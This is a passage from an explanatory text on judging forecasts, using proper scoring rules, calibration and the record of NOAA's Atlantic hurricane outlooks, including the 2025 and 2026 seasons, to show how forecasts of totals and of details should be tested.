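As the wildfire example showed, a forecaster can be perfectly calibrated without knowing where the fire will go. Comparing three rain forecasters shows what is needed besides calibration. It rains on 30 of 100 days. Anna gives a 30 per cent chance of rain every day. Ben gives 60 per cent on 40 days, 24 of which are wet, and 10 per cent on the other 60, 6 of which are wet. Carla sorts the days as Ben does but gives a 100 per cent chance of rain on the 40 days and 0 per cent on the other 60.

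| Forecaster | Calibrated? | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Anna | yes | 0.21 |
| Ben | yes | 0.15 |
| Carla | no | 0.22 |

Anna and Ben are equally well calibrated, but Ben has a better Brier score (the average squared error of the probabilities) because he also tells wet days from dry ones. His score is 0.15 and Anna's is 0.21, so his skill with Anna as the reference is 1 − 0.15/0.21 = 0.29. Carla sorts the days using the same information as Ben, which lowers her score by 0.06, but her exaggeration raises it by 0.07, so she does slightly worse than Anna.

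The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters get the best expected score by giving the probability they actually believe. If the true chance is p and the forecaster states q, the expected score is:

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The second term does not depend on the forecaster, and the first is smallest when q equals p. Absolute error lacks this property. If the true chance of rain is 30 per cent, a forecaster who says so has an expected absolute error of 0.42, while one who says that rain is impossible has an expected error of only 0.30. Forecasters judged by absolute error therefore score best by giving a zero chance to any event whose true chance is below 50 per cent.

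Counting how often outcomes fall inside a stated range isn't a proper score either. A forecaster who claims 70 per cent confidence could match that rate by giving an absurdly wide range seven times in ten and an impossible one the other three times. A proper score for a range that leaves a 15 per cent chance on each side is its width plus 6.67 (2/0.3) times the distance by which the outcome misses it. In May 2020, NOAA forecast 13 to 19 named Atlantic storms. *NOAA's hurricane outlook misses one way* (Olson, 2026) reports that 30 formed. The range's score is 6 + 6.67 × 11, or about 79, whereas a range of the same width that contained the outcome would score 6.

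### The record of the Atlantic hurricane outlooks

NOAA has issued a hurricane outlook every May since 1999 and updates it in August. The outlook now gives separate ranges for named storms, hurricanes, major hurricanes and total energy. Each range should contain the outcome in seven out of ten seasons with similar conditions (NOAA, 2026). The agency makes no seasonal forecast of landfalls, because they depend on weather patterns that are usually predictable only within several days of a storm's arrival.

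Olson, using data that an AI agent compiled, found that the number of named storms fell within the May range in 14 of the 23 seasons from 2003 to 2025. Adding the 2026 season makes it 15 of 24, or 62 per cent. WeatherNation's *Creating the Atlantic Hurricane Preseason Outlook* puts the accuracy of the outlooks at 70 per cent, though not specifically for named storms. The shortfall could easily be chance. If each range had a 70 per cent chance of being right, there would be about a 27 per cent chance of 15 or fewer successes in 24 seasons.

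More tellingly, eight of the nine misses were too low. If a miss were equally likely in either direction, at least eight of nine would be too low only 2 per cent of the time. From 2001 to 2024, the midpoint of the May range in NOAA's *Seasonal Forecasts Verification* averaged 13.9 storms, while an average of 16.4 formed. Olson attributes the bias to the busy phase that began in the Atlantic in 1995, which leaves more room for a season to exceed a moderate forecast than to fall short of it.

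The ranges may also be too narrow. Wesley, Mann and colleagues (2024), in *Bound on forecasting skill for models of North Atlantic tropical cyclone counts*, found that the counts fit a Poisson distribution, the pattern that arises when storms form independently at a rate that depends on the season's conditions. If a forecaster knew that conditions in 2025 favoured 16 storms, the middle of NOAA's May range of 13 to 19, chance alone would still put the count outside that range 38 per cent of the time. The same calculation for the 2026 range of 8 to 14 gives 29 per cent, which leaves almost no allowance for misjudging the conditions. Blake, Pasch and Bell, in *Verification of 12 years of NOAA seasonal hurricane forecasts*, had already recommended wider May ranges. They were surprised that the May ranges were about as wide as the August ones, since forecasters know less in May about El Niño and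 Atlantic sea temperatures.

The outlooks improve on the long-term average by much more in August than in May. Measured by squared error against a constant forecast of 14 storms, the 1991–2020 average, the middle of the outlook range has a skill of 0.09 in May and 0.59 in August for 2001 to 2024. The May score rises to 0.37 if the constant is 12, the average for 1981–2010. Two seasons, 2005 and 2020, account for 59 per cent of the squared error in May.

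Part of the August outlooks' advantage comes from counting storms that have already formed. Blake and colleagues excluded those storms and compared the outlooks with the average of the previous five years. In their record, which ended in 2009, the August outlooks still had 32 to 62 per cent less squared error than that average, depending on the quantity, while the May outlooks were only slightly better than the average.

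Forecasts of the number of storms have little room to improve. Wesley and colleagues estimate that even a forecaster who knew each season's underlying rate would be wrong by about 2.5 storms on average. A simple model with three climate measures, including sea temperatures during the season, already reached that limit and explained about half the year-to-year variance. A version that used sea temperatures from April was wrong by 2.8 storms. Giving a model global maps of sea temperature did not detectably improve its forecasts.

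### The 2025 and 2026 seasons

The May 2025 ranges come from WMO's *NOAA forecasts above average hurricane season* (2025), and the May 2026 ranges come from NOAA's *Early preparation essential to staying safe all season* (2026).

| Quantity | 2025: May range | 2025: outcome | 2026: May range | 2026: August range | 2026: outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named storms | 13–19 | 13 | 8–14 | 7–13 | 10 |
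| Hurricanes | 6–10 | 5 | 3–6 | 2–6 | 1 |
| Major hurricanes | 3–5 | 4 | 1–3 | 0–2 | 1 |

In both 2025 and 2026, the May outlook was right about named storms and major hurricanes but too high for hurricanes. The August outlook was right about all three in 2025 but too high for hurricanes in 2026.

NOAA also gives the chances of an above-normal, near-normal or below-normal season, and a proper score can use all three. Each score below is the sum of the squared errors of the three probabilities. The reference forecast uses the frequencies from 1995 to 2025, when 71 per cent of seasons were above normal, 16 per cent near normal and 13 per cent below. The 2024 chances are from NOAA (2025).

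| Season | May chances: above / near / below | Outcome | Outlook's score | Reference's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 85 / 10 / 5% | above | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| 2025 | 60 / 30 / 10% | above | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| 2026 | 10 / 35 / 55% | below | 0.34 | 1.29 |

The outlook's skill is 0.59 over the three seasons, but −0.16 without 2026. Its whole advantage comes from 2026, the one year when El Niño made the usual busy season unlikely and the forecasters recognised this in advance.

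A verdict can depend on one season because forecasts of slow aggregates get few tests. A daily forecast can be tested hundreds of times a year, but a forecast of 30-year average rainfall can be tested on entirely new data only once every 30 years. NOAA's *Atlantic Hurricane Outlook Archive* lists only 28 outlooks issued in May, and it would take about 84 seasons to tell a true success rate of 60 per cent from one of 70 per cent with reasonable confidence.

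Scoring more quantities in the same season does not solve this. Klotzbach and colleagues, who issue forecasts at Colorado State University, compared nine measures of the 2025 season with ranges published on four dates. The measures fell inside 26 of the 36 ranges, or 72 per cent, close to the intended 70. But all 36 comparisons depend on the same 13 storms, so they amount to far fewer than 36 independent tests.

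Forecasters can run more tests of their method by applying it to past years. Klotzbach's group requires at least 30 years of skill in such tests before it issues a forecast. Even so, two of its early predictors, West African rainfall and a regular reversal of winds high above the equator, have worked less well in recent years. When forecasters choose a method because it fits past years, those years become a weaker test of it.

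### Arguments from one quantity to another

People often use a forecaster's record on one quantity to judge another. How much the first result should count follows from a standard rule of probability:

odds afterwards = odds before × (chance of the result if the claim is true / chance of the result if it is false)

The failure of weather forecasts a month ahead is not evidence against climate projections, because that failure is equally likely whether or not the projections are sound. A failure to predict detail does count against a forecast of the total when a sound forecast would usually get the detail right too, as with the ignition of the bookcase at Dalmarnock. If sound models fail a test of detail one time in five and unsound models fail it four times in five, a failure cuts the odds that the model is sound to a quarter of what they were.

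Judging each quantity separately also matters when someone cites success on the total as a reason to trust the detail. In NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026), the agency's administrator said that predicting El Niño months ahead had helped it forecast the season accurately. The season was below normal, as NOAA had thought most likely, but that gave Florida residents little guidance about whether a hurricane would hit them. The only hurricane of 2026, Isaias, struck near Destin in the Florida Panhandle, according to WeatherNation's *2026 Hurricane Season Wrap-Up* (2026). In 2025, an above-normal season, no hurricane struck the continental United States, but Melissa hit Jamaica as a Category 5 hurricane.

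Such mismatches are unsurprising. An average of 1.6 hurricanes a year struck the continental United States from 1900 to 2020. If landfalls follow a Poisson distribution, a year with average risk has a 20 per cent chance of none. In 2025, storm energy in the western Atlantic was 37 per cent above average. If the expected number of landfalls rose by the same proportion, the chance of none would still be 11 per cent.

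Even for the same storm, a forecast may succeed on one detail and fail on another. In 2025, the National Hurricane Center's forecasts of where Atlantic storms would go were better than its average for the previous five years at every lead time, but rapid changes in strength made its intensity forecasts worse (CIRA, 2026).

Accurate forecasts of a total support forecasts of a detail that the total largely controls, so a good record on global warming is stronger evidence for forecasts of local temperature than of local rainfall. Klotzbach's group uses its forecast of storm energy to adjust the odds that a storm will pass near each stretch of coast. This is reasonable because the odds change gradually with the total, but it does not identify which places storms will hit.

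Forecasters whose details failed may say that they were right about the general picture, but if they never stated that picture beforehand, they can choose it to fit the outcome. If there are ten independent totals to choose from, and each has a 30 per cent chance of agreeing with the forecast by luck, the chance that at least one agrees is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97 per cent. A milder version of this problem is choosing afterwards which forecast to score. NOAA's summary of 2025 correctly reported that the season had fallen within the August ranges, but it did not mention that the May range for hurricanes had failed.

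Falling back on the total is legitimate if the forecaster published it in advance or if it follows from the original forecast by a fixed rule. The forecaster who put the rainstorm one cell away can fairly claim to have predicted the total rainfall, because anyone could have added up the map beforehand. Klotzbach's group predicted eight or nine hurricanes in 2025 and five formed, yet it calls the forecast successful because its main measure is energy. It had published energy forecasts of 140 to 155, and the outcome was 133. Goldenberg (2004), in *How has the official U.S. Government (NOAA) seasonal hurricane outlook done*, gives a similar reason for treating energy as the main test of NOAA's early outlooks. The method forecast energy first and derived the storm counts from past years with similar energy. The energy range had held every year since 1998, but all three counts were rarely right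 together. If a forecaster did not publish the total, an apparent success is still a reason to forecast it next time and check the result.

Detailed stories can also mislead a forecast's audience. In the early 1980s, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found that people judged a deadly flood caused by a Californian earthquake to be more likely than a deadly flood anywhere in North America from any cause. The first can't be more likely, because every such flood is also an example of the second. Adding detail to a forecast can't make it more probable.

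Someone might have forecast in May 2026 that El Niño would limit the Atlantic to a single hurricane, which would strike the Florida Panhandle in October. That forecast would have come true, but it would have been a poor bet. NOAA gave a below-normal season a 55 per cent chance. If we assume a 5 per cent chance of only one hurricane in such a season, a 10 per cent chance that it would hit the Panhandle and a 20 per cent chance that it would do so in October, the full forecast had a probability of about 1 in 1,800.

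If a scenario describes a plausible route to an outcome that people had thought impossible, they should raise their estimate of that outcome, even though the scenario can't be more likely than the outcome itself. A scenario also gives people more to check. A forecaster who publishes a single scenario and gets several unrelated details right has given better evidence of understanding than a forecaster who predicted only a bad year.
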